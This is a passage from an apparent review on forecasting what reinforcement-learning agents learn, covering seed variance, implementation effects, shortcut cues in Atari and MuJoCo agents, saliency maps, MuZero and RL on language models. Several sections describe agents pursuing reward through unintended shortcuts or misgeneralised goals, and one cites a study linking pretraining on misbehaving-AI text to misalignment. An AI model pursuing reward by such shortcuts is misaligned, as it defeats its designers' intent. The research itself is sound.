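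Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured the spread in Atari more thoroughly. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games of Atari 100K. They scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average person gets 1, and took the median over games. They then drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see how much a published result would have changed with other seeds. It took 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement in the median, and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs, so at least one pair of algorithms may be ranked in the wrong order.

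They recommend replacing the median with the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs, and its confidence intervals are reasonably accurate from about ten. It suits Atari well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) points out that a few runs with unusually high scores often inflate the mean there. But someone who wants to know whether any agent will behave strangely should look closely at the runs this measure drops.

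### Two programs with the same name

Published algorithms leave many details to the programmer. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes nine such details in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper mentions only in passing or not at all. For example, the code rescales rewards, sometimes lowers the learning rate during training, and sets the initial weights in a particular way. The researchers trained agents using PPO and TRPO with and without these details to measure how much they matter. Each average return below comes from at least 80 agents.

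| Core algorithm | Extra details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Adding the implementation details to TRPO raised its return by 9%, 21% and 76% in the three tasks. Without them in either algorithm, switching from TRPO to PPO changed the return by −2%, 5% and 15%. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice of core algorithm has little effect once the details are the same. That conclusion is too strong for Humanoid, where TRPO had a 28% higher return than PPO when both used the details.

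They also found that the largest changes to an action's probability in one update consistently exceeded PPO's limit on such changes. The limit has no effect until the ratio of new to old probability has passed it, and each update starts from a ratio of 1, so a large first step can overshoot. Versions of PPO without the limit often did about as well, given enough tuning. A forecaster who relied on the published description would therefore have given the limit too much weight.

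Results can vary just as much between implementations of the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. Settings matter too. When they gave PPO a larger policy network in Hopper, its return fell from 2,790 to 61.

Newer programs have the same problem. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three of them beat the human score in half of their runs, while the other two did so in less than 15%. Even the three better implementations differed significantly from each other in nine games.

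The researchers traced the differences mainly to the code. In a smaller comparison of DQN programs, one program began reducing random exploration immediately and another waited until much later. At the start of a game, one of the two filled in missing frames with copies and the other with zeros. Hundal and colleagues then repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of DDPG, and two of the three outcomes they checked were reversed.

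The training code is available before training starts, unlike the effect of the random seed. A forecast for "PPO" should name the implementation and its settings, and a forecasting method fitted to agents from one implementation needs a new test before anyone applies it to agents from another.

### Agents that choose their own data

Because an agent's actions shape its data, early luck can be self-reinforcing. Suppose a maze contains two equally good treasures, and one agent happens to find the left one first. It becomes more likely to go left, so it collects more experience there and may never see the other treasure. Another agent with the same setup may do the opposite. The training distribution therefore depends partly on what the agent learns along the way, and a forecaster can't determine it from the environment alone.

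In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) separated the data from the agent that produces it by training pairs of agents on 57 Atari games with a version of DQN. The active agent in each pair played the game and learned as usual. The passive agent started from different random weights and trained on the same batches in the same order, but never chose the actions. The design follows a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals saw the same things but only one controlled their movements.

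The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been good enough for the active agent, so the data alone did not determine what an agent learned. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states the active agent visited, averaged over the games. This figure probably overstates how differently they would play, because in many states the choice of action hardly matters. But the passive agents also scored much lower, so many of the disagreements must have lowered their scores.

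The likely cause is that each agent's network has to estimate the values of actions that rarely appear in the data. Suppose a game has 18 actions and the active agent acts at random 1% of the time. Each action other than its preferred one appears in about one in 1,800 visits to a state. If the active agent overestimates such an action, it soon tries the action and corrects the mistake. A passive agent that makes the same mistake gets almost no data to correct it. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agents strongly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training.

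Several further experiments support this explanation:

- Giving the passive agent the active agent's learning targets stopped the overestimation but closed only a small part of the gap in scores.
- More random exploration by the active agent narrowed the gap relative to the active agent's own score.
- Training the passive agent more often on the same data made it worse.
- When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

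In one version, the two agents began as copies of one trained agent. The active copy stopped learning but kept playing, and the passive copy kept training on the data this produced. In all but the easiest games, the passive copy's performance soon collapsed, even though it had started with a good policy and was training on data generated by that same policy.

So a complete record of an agent's experience is not enough to predict what another network would learn from it. How much this matters in practice depends on the algorithm. These experiments used methods that learn action values, which have to estimate the values of untried actions. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network to imitate the active network's outputs directly, the gap became much smaller and in some games vanished.

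### Networks that change as they learn

The network's capacity to learn, called its plasticity, also changes during training. It can shrink, for example, when units stop responding to their inputs. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training pushes a unit's input below zero in every state, small changes to its weights no longer affect its output. The gradient for those weights is then zero, so the unit stays off unless changes elsewhere in the network revive it. A network that loses many units has fewer left for later learning. ReLUs are still a reasonable choice in general, since they or a close variant usually did best in Henderson and colleagues' tests.

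Early experience can also have too much influence because the agent has more time to reuse it. Suppose an agent stores every step of a 100,000-step run and makes one update per step, each on 32 randomly chosen stored steps. It will use a step from time $t$ about $32\ln(100{,}000/t)$ times by the end:

| Step recorded at | Expected number of uses |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 147 |
| 10,000 | 74 |
| 50,000 | 22 |
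| 90,000 | 3 |

The agent therefore trains about seven times as often on a step from the first 1% of the run as on one from the middle. Since the early steps come from a nearly random policy, chance events in that period can have lasting effects. A higher updates-to-data ratio proportionally increases the number of times the agent trains on each step, while discarding old steps makes these counts more even.

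The learning targets change during training too. In the five-cell corridor with γ at 0.9, the correct values of going down from cells 1, 2 and 3 rise smoothly, from 0.81 to 0.90 to 1. But if Q-learning with a learning rate of 1 updates all the cells at once, the values are 0, 0 and 1 after the first round, and 0, 0.90 and 1 after the second. The learner therefore has to fit a sharp jump early on between neighbouring cells whose correct values are close. This does no harm in a table, but a network that learns to treat neighbouring states very differently may generalise less well between them later, even though the final value function is smooth.

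It is therefore risky to predict what an agent will learn from the final rewards and data alone. Two agents with the same current data may respond differently because one trained on something else first. For example, some agents already preferred red from earlier training when they began training on red crosses.

### The RL perceptron

Since so many things interact, some theorists have looked for a model simple enough that they can predict the whole course of its learning. In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) study an agent with a single layer of weights, $w$. At each step of an episode, the agent sees a list of $D$ random numbers, $x$, and chooses between two actions according to the sign of $w \cdot x$. A second set of weights, the *teacher*, determines the correct action in the same way. The agent never sees the correct actions. In the basic version, it gets a reward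 at the end of the episode only if all $T$ of its decisions were correct.

The agent learns by a simplified form of REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient algorithm. After a successful episode, it changes its weights to make the same actions more likely. With many inputs, the random details average out, and two numbers are enough to describe the agent. $R$ measures how well its weights line up with the teacher's, and $Q$ measures how large they are. Their ratio $\rho = R/\sqrt{Q}$, called the overlap, is 0 for a random agent and 1 for a perfect one. It determines the chance $P$ that one decision is correct:

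$$P = 1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

With no penalty for failure, Patel and colleagues derive these equations for learning:

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha} = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(1+\rho)\,P^{T-1}$$

$$\frac{dQ}{d\alpha} = \eta\sqrt{\frac{2Q}{\pi}}\,(1+\rho)\,P^{T-1} + \frac{\eta^2}{T}\,P^{T}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the number of training episodes divided by $D$, and $\eta$ combines the learning rate and the size of the reward. Anyone who knows the starting values of $R$ and $Q$ can solve the equations step by step and get the whole learning curve without training an agent. The solutions closely matched simulations with 900 inputs.

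The factor $P^{T-1}$ explains why the return can stay flat for a long time and then jump. For an episode with 12 decisions, the formula for $P$ gives:

| Overlap with the teacher | Chance that one decision is correct | Chance of a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 58% |

An agent halfway to the teacher's weights still almost never earns a reward, so its return shows hardly any progress. The equations track the overlap between the agent's weights and the teacher's, and can predict when the return will jump.

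Penalising failure helps the agent leave the flat stretch sooner because it then also learns from unsuccessful episodes, but a large penalty can trap it at a bad end point. Patel and colleagues study this in a version where the weights keep a fixed size. For some combinations of reward and penalty, which they call *easy*, every agent ends at the same overlap, though this may be poor if the penalty is high. Other combinations, which they call *hybrid-hard*, have one good and one bad stable end point, and an agent that starts at random will very probably reach the bad one. The hybrid-hard region is smaller with 8 decisions per episode than with 13, and it disappears when episodes are short enough. Learning becomes very slow as the penalty approaches the edge of this region.

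A forecaster can use these regions as a rough guide to when the seed will matter. Different seeds should lead to similar agents if there is only one end point, but if there are two, chance can determine which one an agent reaches. In simulations with a high penalty, random fluctuations occasionally let an agent escape from the bad end point to the good one, and the results varied a lot between runs. The equations describe the typical agent, so they would not predict those escapes.

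The model also predicts a trade-off between speed and accuracy. If the agent can earn a reward with only some of its 13 decisions correct, it gets rewards earlier and learns faster at first. But some of those rewards reinforce mistakes, so it ends up less accurate than an agent trained with a stricter rule.

Patel and colleagues tested this on a modified version of Bossfight, a Procgen game. The agent could only move left or right, could not defeat the enemy, and won by surviving 100 steps of incoming fire. They trained some agents with four lives and others with one, then tested all of them with one life. Over ten runs of each kind, the agents that trained with one life learned more slowly but eventually did better. A deeper network playing a variant of Pong showed the same trade-off.

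This confirms the direction of an effect, but the equations did not predict the learning curves in either game. The modified Bossfight also resembles the model closely, with two actions, a reward only for survival and a policy network with one layer. The biggest difference from ordinary reinforcement learning is that actions in the model do not affect what the agent sees next. This makes the mathematics tractable but removes the feedback that proved so important in the experiments with paired Atari agents.

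### Predicting the order in which policies appear

A newer theory deals with realistic networks but makes less precise predictions. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, apply *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics for models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. They analyse an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities after each episode. For a group of similar settings around a policy $w$, they show that after $n$ episodes

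$$F_n \approx n\,G_n(w) + \lambda \ln n$$

The learner favours the group with the smallest $F_n$. In the formula, $G_n$ is the policy's estimated regret, and the *local learning coefficient* λ measures how precisely the weights must be set. In the simplest cases, λ is half the number of weights that need exact values, so the formula is a more rigorous version of the argument that training favours simple goals.

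The first term grows faster than the second, so the learner can start with a simple policy and later switch to a more complex one. Suppose the simple policy has a regret of 0.10 and a λ of 30, and the complex one has a regret of 0.02 and a λ of 60. The learner switches when $n/\ln n$ equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret, which is 30/0.08 = 375. That corresponds to about 3,000 episodes.

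The theorem doesn't cover the gradient descent that developers use, and Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship is still unknown. They therefore use the formula to generate predictions to test. Training should move through stages, and at each transition regret should fall suddenly while λ rises. Other researchers had already seen learning in stages, so the rise in λ is the more informative prediction.

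They tested it with a mouse and cheese in an open 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in a fixed share of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. They trained a deep convolutional network with REINFORCE, and the grid was small enough for them to calculate the network's regret exactly.

In one typical training run, the mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed reliably for the top left, passing through the cheese if it could on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Regret dropped and λ rose at both transitions. The same pattern held across experiments with 25 seeds, and λ in the first stage was consistently around 28. During the last stage, λ gradually fell while the policy stayed nearly the same. This also fits the formula, which favours the simpler of two settings with equal regret.

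The result is relevant to goal misgeneralisation because a mouse that stopped training in the second stage would go to the corner and miss cheese that was not on its way. An agent's goal can thus depend on when training ends. The theory suggests that the corner policy should come before the cheese policy, but it can't yet be used to predict when the switch will happen. That calculation requires the regret and λ of both policies, and the researchers estimated λ from networks they had already trained. The evidence also comes from one small environment and one simple algorithm.

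### Forecasting a distribution over agents

Since one setup can produce many agents, the forecast should be a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an agent will go to the corner, 25% that it will go to the cheese and 5% that it will do neither. This can be the best possible forecast. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents split about evenly between red and green lines, so even a perfect forecaster working from the setup could only have given each colour about a 50% chance for any one agent. The forecaster could still have predicted the split exactly, but checking that would require many agents.

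How many depends on the claim. The figures below come from standard calculations.

| Claim to test | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| The average return, to within 10%, if agents vary as PPO did in HalfCheetah | About 70 |
| 80% of agents have a certain habit, rather than 50% | About 20 |
| 80% of agents have the habit, rather than 70% | About 120 |
| One agent in 500 behaves strangely (for a 95% chance of seeing at least one) | About 1,500 |

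In the second row, the tester accepts the 80% forecast if at least 14 of the 20 agents have the habit. The tester will then accept the forecast 91% of the time if the true share is 80%, and 6% of the time if it is 50%. In the third row, the tester allows a 5% risk of wrongly favouring 80% and a 20% risk of wrongly favouring 70%.

Training agents with the usual three to five random seeds can reveal only very large errors in a forecast. Even if 25 agents all behave as expected, the same setup might still produce different behavior in one agent in ten.

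The last row of the table is feasible in a small maze, where training an agent takes 40 minutes and 1,500 agents would need about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. Full-length Atari training takes much longer. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days of processor time, or about four days per run. At that rate, training 1,500 agents on a single game would take around 16 years on one processor.

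## Checking what trained Atari and MuJoCo agents rely on

Training many agents shows how much they vary, but not why any one of them acts as it does. An agent can earn a high return by relying on something that only correlates with what its designers intended it to use. A tester can check for this by changing the environment and watching what the agent does, or by examining the agent's network.

Changing the environment is the more direct check. If someone alters one object and the agent's behaviour changes, the behaviour depends on that object in some way. But a low score may mean that the agent relied on the wrong thing, that the new version is harder, or that the screen differs from those the network was trained on. The method also covers only the changes someone thinks to try.

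Examining the network can suggest changes that nobody had considered. But a network may contain information that has no effect on its actions, so the tester still has to intervene, as the researchers who studied the cheese-maze network did. Both checks require a finished agent, so they can only test forecasts made earlier.

### One filled line in Amidar

Amidar is an Atari game in which the player walks along a grid of lines and scores the first time it covers each segment. Touching one of five enemies ends the episode. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a copy of the game in which they could change any part of the board. The player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a fixed timetable.

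The researchers wanted to test the agent in situations it could not have met in training. Starting it on a board with one segment already filled guarantees this, because no sequence of actions in the normal game leads there. Starting it from a position that a human player had reached is less reliable, since the agent may have passed through the same position while exploring.

The agent was an improved version of DQN, trained for about 50 million actions. In one example, filling one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, although this left the board slightly closer to completion. The agent did worst when the researchers filled one to four segments or started the player in a random place. In these cases it mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had covered any segments.

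Perhaps the altered games were just harder. To check, the researchers trained a new agent on each altered version and compared its score with the ordinary agent's score in the ordinary game:

| Change at the start of the game | Score of an agent trained with the change |
|---|---|
| One extra line segment | 94% |
| Random starting place | 90% |
| One to four segments filled | 77% |
| One enemy moved along its path | 74% |
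| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

An agent can therefore learn to play well from a random starting place or with some segments filled, so difficulty does not explain those two collapses. The last row is odd because fewer enemies should make the game easier, so the results for that change are hard to interpret.

The agent's value estimates did not predict its failures. Their errors were small and centred on zero in the ordinary game, but in the altered games and in positions away from its usual path, the agent consistently expected more reward than it got. Activity in the network's last layer was more informative. Witty and colleagues compared this activity in the altered games with that in training, and found that the agent did worst in the states that were furthest from anything in training. A tester could use this distance to detect likely failures, although the researchers noticed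 the pattern after the failures and did not use it to forecast new ones.

The game's rules include the fixed start and the timetable, so a forecaster could have predicted that training hardly constrains what the agent does away from its usual path. An experiment with more varied training supports that explanation. When each training episode began with 50 random actions, the agent earned almost twice as much as the ordinary agent in the altered games and from positions reached by human players. But nothing in the rules indicates that the ordinary agent would stand still.

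### Atari agents in easier games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* extends this kind of test to 17 Atari games. The game code is not public, so the researchers changed the console's memory while a game was running. For instance, they can hold a car still by repeatedly overwriting its position. They call the collection of modified games HackAtari.

Most of the changes make a game easier or alter only its appearance. The researchers argue that if people do as well or better after a change and an agent does much worse, the agent must have learned to choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. They tested six kinds of agent, each trained for 200 million frames on the original games, and recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes and then played one altered version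 for another 15. The results cover 128 people, with eight or nine per game.

The table gives typical scores before and after the change for ten of those games. IMPALA is an actor-critic algorithm designed to run on many machines at once.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
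| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite | Ice blocks lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| River Raid | Shooting only at unavoidable obstacles | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Boxing | Player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
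| Breakout | Paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a motorway, and PPO agents mostly failed to cross once the traffic had stopped. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey, and neither algorithm's agents scored any points once every danger was removed.

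The comparison with people needs some care, though. The researchers chose these 15 changes because most agents did badly on them, so the table shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. Across all 32 changes tested, PPO's score fell by more than half in 18 and rose in six. People also played the altered version last, when they had the most practice. They were beginners, and in Pong they were already losing by 15 points before the change. The largest possible loss is 21, so their scores had little room to fall. PPO's score after the change was about the same as theirs.

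The failures also seem to have different causes. PPO's network receives the screen in greyscale, so recolouring the ball changes its brightness, and the network may no longer detect it. Recolouring all the bricks in Breakout did no harm (391 → 413). The agent evidently depended on the brightness of the paddle or the ball but not on that of the bricks. A forecaster could have noted beforehand that all these colours stay the same in training, but that alone would not have shown which colour change would do harm.

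In Kangaroo, the agents were probably following the reward. Punching monkeys earns points, as do collecting fruit and reaching the joey, and the researchers observed that agents prioritised killing enemies over the rescue. Someone who compared the points available from each activity before training might well have predicted this. An agent that earned its score by punching has nothing to do when the monkeys are gone. This fault differs from relying on a misleading clue, because the game does reward punching.

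Freeway is harder to explain. When the cars were stopped at the edge of the screen, PPO scored 39, better than in the original game, while IMPALA fell from 33 to 11. With the other arrangement of stopped cars, PPO did badly and IMPALA did well. Perhaps PPO had learned to wait for a car in its path to move on, which a stopped car never does. IMPALA's results would need a different explanation, and both explanations would have been made after seeing the results.

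On average over the altered games, IMPALA still scored above expert human players. The researchers suggest that the way it collects data and updates its policy may help, but they did not test this. IMPALA also used a larger network than most of the other agents. Colour changes hardly affected agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, but most changes to how the game works still caused large drops in their performance.

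### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered the Pong result by chance while building agents whose decisions people can read, as described in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their program extracts the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between the ball and a paddle. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree. When they inspected how such agents played Pong, they found that an agent can place its paddle using the opponent's paddle rather than the ball.

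This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle toward the ball's height, so the two heights are closely correlated. Suppose the opponent's paddle always stays within four pixels of the ball's height, and the agent's paddle extends eight pixels above and below its centre. An agent that copies the opponent's height will then hit every ball, and so will an agent that follows the ball. Their returns are identical, so ordinary Pong does not distinguish between them.

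Delfosse and colleagues tried two interventions on agents that learn from pixels. In the first, they made the opponent invisible but left it playing as usual. The agent then failed even to catch the ball. This fits the explanation, but the network might instead have failed because a screen with only one paddle is unlike anything in training.

The second test is better. The opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent has hit it back. Both paddles and the ball remain visible, and the game is easier because the opponent is often out of position. Only the correlation has gone. In the later HackAtari tests, five of the six kinds of agent went from winning to losing heavily:

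| Algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN. The first five rows are good evidence that the opponent's movement matters to these agents. They don't prove that each agent copies the opponent's height, since an agent could use the movement in some other way. A better test would record where the agent puts its paddle when the opponent's paddle is high and the ball arrives low.

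Researchers could have predicted that the shortcut was available. The opponent moves by a simple rule, so a list of what stays constant in ordinary Pong could have included "the opponent is level with the ball", and that item leads directly to the test that breaks the correlation. But the list would not have shown whether agents would use the shortcut, and IMPALA's score hardly changed in that test. Researchers had been training agents on Pong for about ten years before anyone reported the problem.

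The explanation, once found, led to a successful prediction. An agent that relies on the opponent should fail when the opponent stops following the ball, and this held for several algorithms besides the one the researchers first studied. The explanation also suggested a remedy. The researchers removed the opponent's position from the relations that their readable agents could use, which corrected the problem by forcing the agents to rely on the ball.

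### Constants in a simulated body

A MuJoCo agent usually receives a list of positions and speeds, so it cannot confuse colours with shapes. In the standard tasks, the physics is the same in every episode, including the body's mass and the floor's friction. A gait that works only with those values therefore gets as much reward in training as one that works with many.

A foot slips when the sideways force on it, divided by the downward force, exceeds the floor's friction coefficient. Suppose one hopping agent pushes off with a ratio of 0.6 and another with a ratio of 0.3, and both move equally fast on a training floor with a coefficient of 1. If a tester lowers the coefficient to 0.5, only the first agent slips.

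The two kinds of check can work together here. The tester can measure the forces on the ordinary floor, predict that the first agent will start slipping at a friction coefficient of about 0.6, and then change the floor to test this. The prediction is numerical and could easily be wrong, but making it requires a trained agent. Before training, the tester can tell from the setup that friction never varies, but not which gait the agent will learn.

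An algorithm designed to generalise may not avoid the problem. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) compared ordinary algorithms with several specialised ones on a varied set of environments. They tested the agents both inside and outside the range of conditions used in training, and the ordinary algorithms generalised better. A forecaster who had relied on what the specialised algorithms were designed to do would therefore have predicted wrongly. The comparison ranks algorithms, so it doesn't indicate which physical constants a particular agent depends on.

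### Saliency maps of Atari agents

A *saliency map* marks the parts of the screen that affect a network's output most. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make one by blurring a small patch of the current frame and measuring how much the policy's output changes. They repeat this for patches all over the screen. The score for a patch centred at position $(i,j)$ is

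$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{ij}$ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame, and $\pi_u$ is the list of numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. If blurring the ball changes the outputs for two actions from 2.0 and 0.5 to 1.0 and 0.5, the score is 0.5. If blurring the background doesn't change the outputs, the score is 0.

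The researchers also tested the method on agents they had trained to rely on a known cue. They added a few pixels to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained one set of agents to imitate the expert while seeing these hints. A control set saw random pixels in the same place. Both sets played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games because the first set depended on the hint pixels.

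They also showed videos of two Breakout agents, one from each set, to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who correctly chose the control agent rose from 35% without the maps to 58% with them. Even with the maps, about four in ten students chose wrongly or couldn't tell.

This was an easy case, since a sensible Breakout agent has no reason to look at the top edge of the screen. In Pong the misleading clue is a paddle, which a good player might also look at. The maps Delfosse and colleagues made for their Pong agents seemed reassuring because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, but they argue that such a map shows that an object matters without showing why. The agent could be using the opponent's paddle to aim away from it or to guess where the ball is, and the map would highlight the paddle in either case.

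Greydanus and colleagues reached a different conclusion about their own Pong agent, which beat the opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. The map showed that, as the ball approached, the agent's choice depended on little besides its own paddle, not even on the ball. From watching it play, they had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. After seeing the map, they concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this particular opponent.

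That may be right, but the map is weak evidence for it. The agent has a memory, and the method blurs only the latest frame. If the agent had already worked out the ball's path from earlier frames, blurring the ball would change little, even though the agent was relying on it. The researchers acknowledge that memory matters and describe their work on it as preliminary. They could have tested their conclusion by making the opponent or the ball move slightly differently. An agent replaying a fixed series of moves would miss, while one that followed the ball would adjust.

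The maps were more useful for finding faults in weak agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents did not track the ghosts they needed to avoid. This led the researchers to examine the reward and notice that being caught by a ghost earned zero rather than a penalty, so the agent lost only the points it might have earned later. Anyone could have read this in the reward function before training.

### What MuZero's model can evaluate

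Some agents contain a model of their environment, and a forecaster might hope to use it to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. MuZero is the best-known example. It encodes the current state as a list of numbers, and its model predicts how an action will change the list and what reward will follow. Before each move, it searches through possible sequences of actions in this model. MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and policies accurately, but its training doesn't require the model to reproduce the next screen.

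*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) starts from the hypothesis that MuZero's model should be less accurate about policies MuZero has never followed, because the model learns from data collected by MuZero's own past policies. If so, planning with the model could improve the policy only to a limited extent, because the search would misjudge the better alternatives.

They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of $h$ actions with the rewards that the real environment gave:

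$$\text{error} = \left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_k - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_k\right|$$

Here $r_k$ is the real reward at step $k$ and $u_k$ is the predicted one. For MuZero's own policy, the predictions were very accurate over short sequences and got worse over longer ones.

The main test covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. The researchers ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. In all three environments and at different stages of training, the error tended to be larger for less likely sequences.

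They also tested whether a model from early in training could be used to evaluate the same agent's later policies. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the errors were large, so an early model could not reliably be used to identify the better policy the agent would eventually learn. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the researchers looked only five steps ahead in that game.

To see how much this matters for planning, they let the search explore freely instead of favouring the actions that MuZero's policy network recommends. They also replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend mainly on the model. Free search had some success in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole, it did much better with a perfect model of the environment. Guiding the search with the policy network improved the results.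 Measurements in Cart Pole suggest this was partly because the guided search stayed closer to familiar actions, where the model's errors were smaller.

MuZero plays well, and in normal use its search clearly improves on its policy network alone. Its model is good enough for the situations that the agent's own choices lead to. But it would be a mistake to use the model to judge how well a very different strategy would work, or to predict what the agent would learn with more training.

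Unlike the explanations of Pong and Freeway, this result began as a prediction. He and colleagues reasoned from how the agent collects its data to where the model would be wrong, then measured the errors. The reasoning uses only facts about the training process, so someone could have made the same prediction before training any agents. The hypothesis predicted the direction of the effect, but not how large the errors would be or that free search would partly work in Cart Pole and fail completely in Lunar Lander.

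## Predicting what reinforcement learning does to a language model

Unlike MuZero, which learns its model of the world entirely from its own play, a language model is trained on a vast amount of human text before reinforcement learning begins. Its first attempts at a task are therefore already sensible, and its behaviour out of distribution depends on that text as well as on the reward. To predict the effect of a reward, a forecaster needs to know how often the model already produces the rewarded behaviour and what else it associates with that behaviour.

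### What the model does before the first reward

Researchers call the product of the initial training on text the *base model*. Because GRPO learns by comparing a group of answers to the same problem, a group in which every answer is wrong teaches the model nothing about solving it. The same is true if every answer is right. If the base model solves a problem with probability $p$ and each group has $G$ answers, the chance that a group contains both kinds is

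$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers per group and a $p$ of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a group is useful is about 0.8%, so a run of 10,000 groups would produce about 80 useful ones on average. With a $p$ of 1 in a million, the average would be 0.08, and more than nine in ten such runs would produce no successes. Random exploration in a grid world has the same problem. But a base model's $p$ comes from human text, so it can be high even for a long solution if people often write that solution down.

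*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses a similar count to predict whether learning will take off. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on games played by an ideal Bayesian player, which weighs earlier beliefs against new evidence exactly. Before reinforcement learning, the models gave up on a failing action about as often as that player would. Whether reinforcement learning made them stubborn depended on how often the right action succeeded under the base model and how much experience the run provided. The number of useful groups a run needed changed with the learning rate, the optimiser and the model's size, so a forecaster still has to find that threshold for each setup.

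The choice of text also matters. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents about misbehaving AI systems made the models misbehave more, and adding documents about well-behaved ones cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

### Rewards that carry no information

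According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can improve substantially with random or incorrect rewards. Someone who looked only at the reward would not expect random rewards to help. If a program rewards each answer to a mathematics problem by tossing a coin, right and wrong answers receive the same reward on average, so the forecast would be no improvement.

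*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines three rewards of this kind, following Shao and colleagues. The random reward is 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the answer. The inverted reward is positive for wrong answers and zero for right ones. The third rewards matching the wrong answers that the model gives most often.

One explanation is that the base model had already seen the test problems (contamination). *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that the meaningless rewards switch the model from working out answers to recalling memorised ones. If that is right, a model that never saw the problems should not improve in this way. But the researchers counted every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. That assumes part of what they needed to show, because a model that had learned to reason better would also get more questions right.

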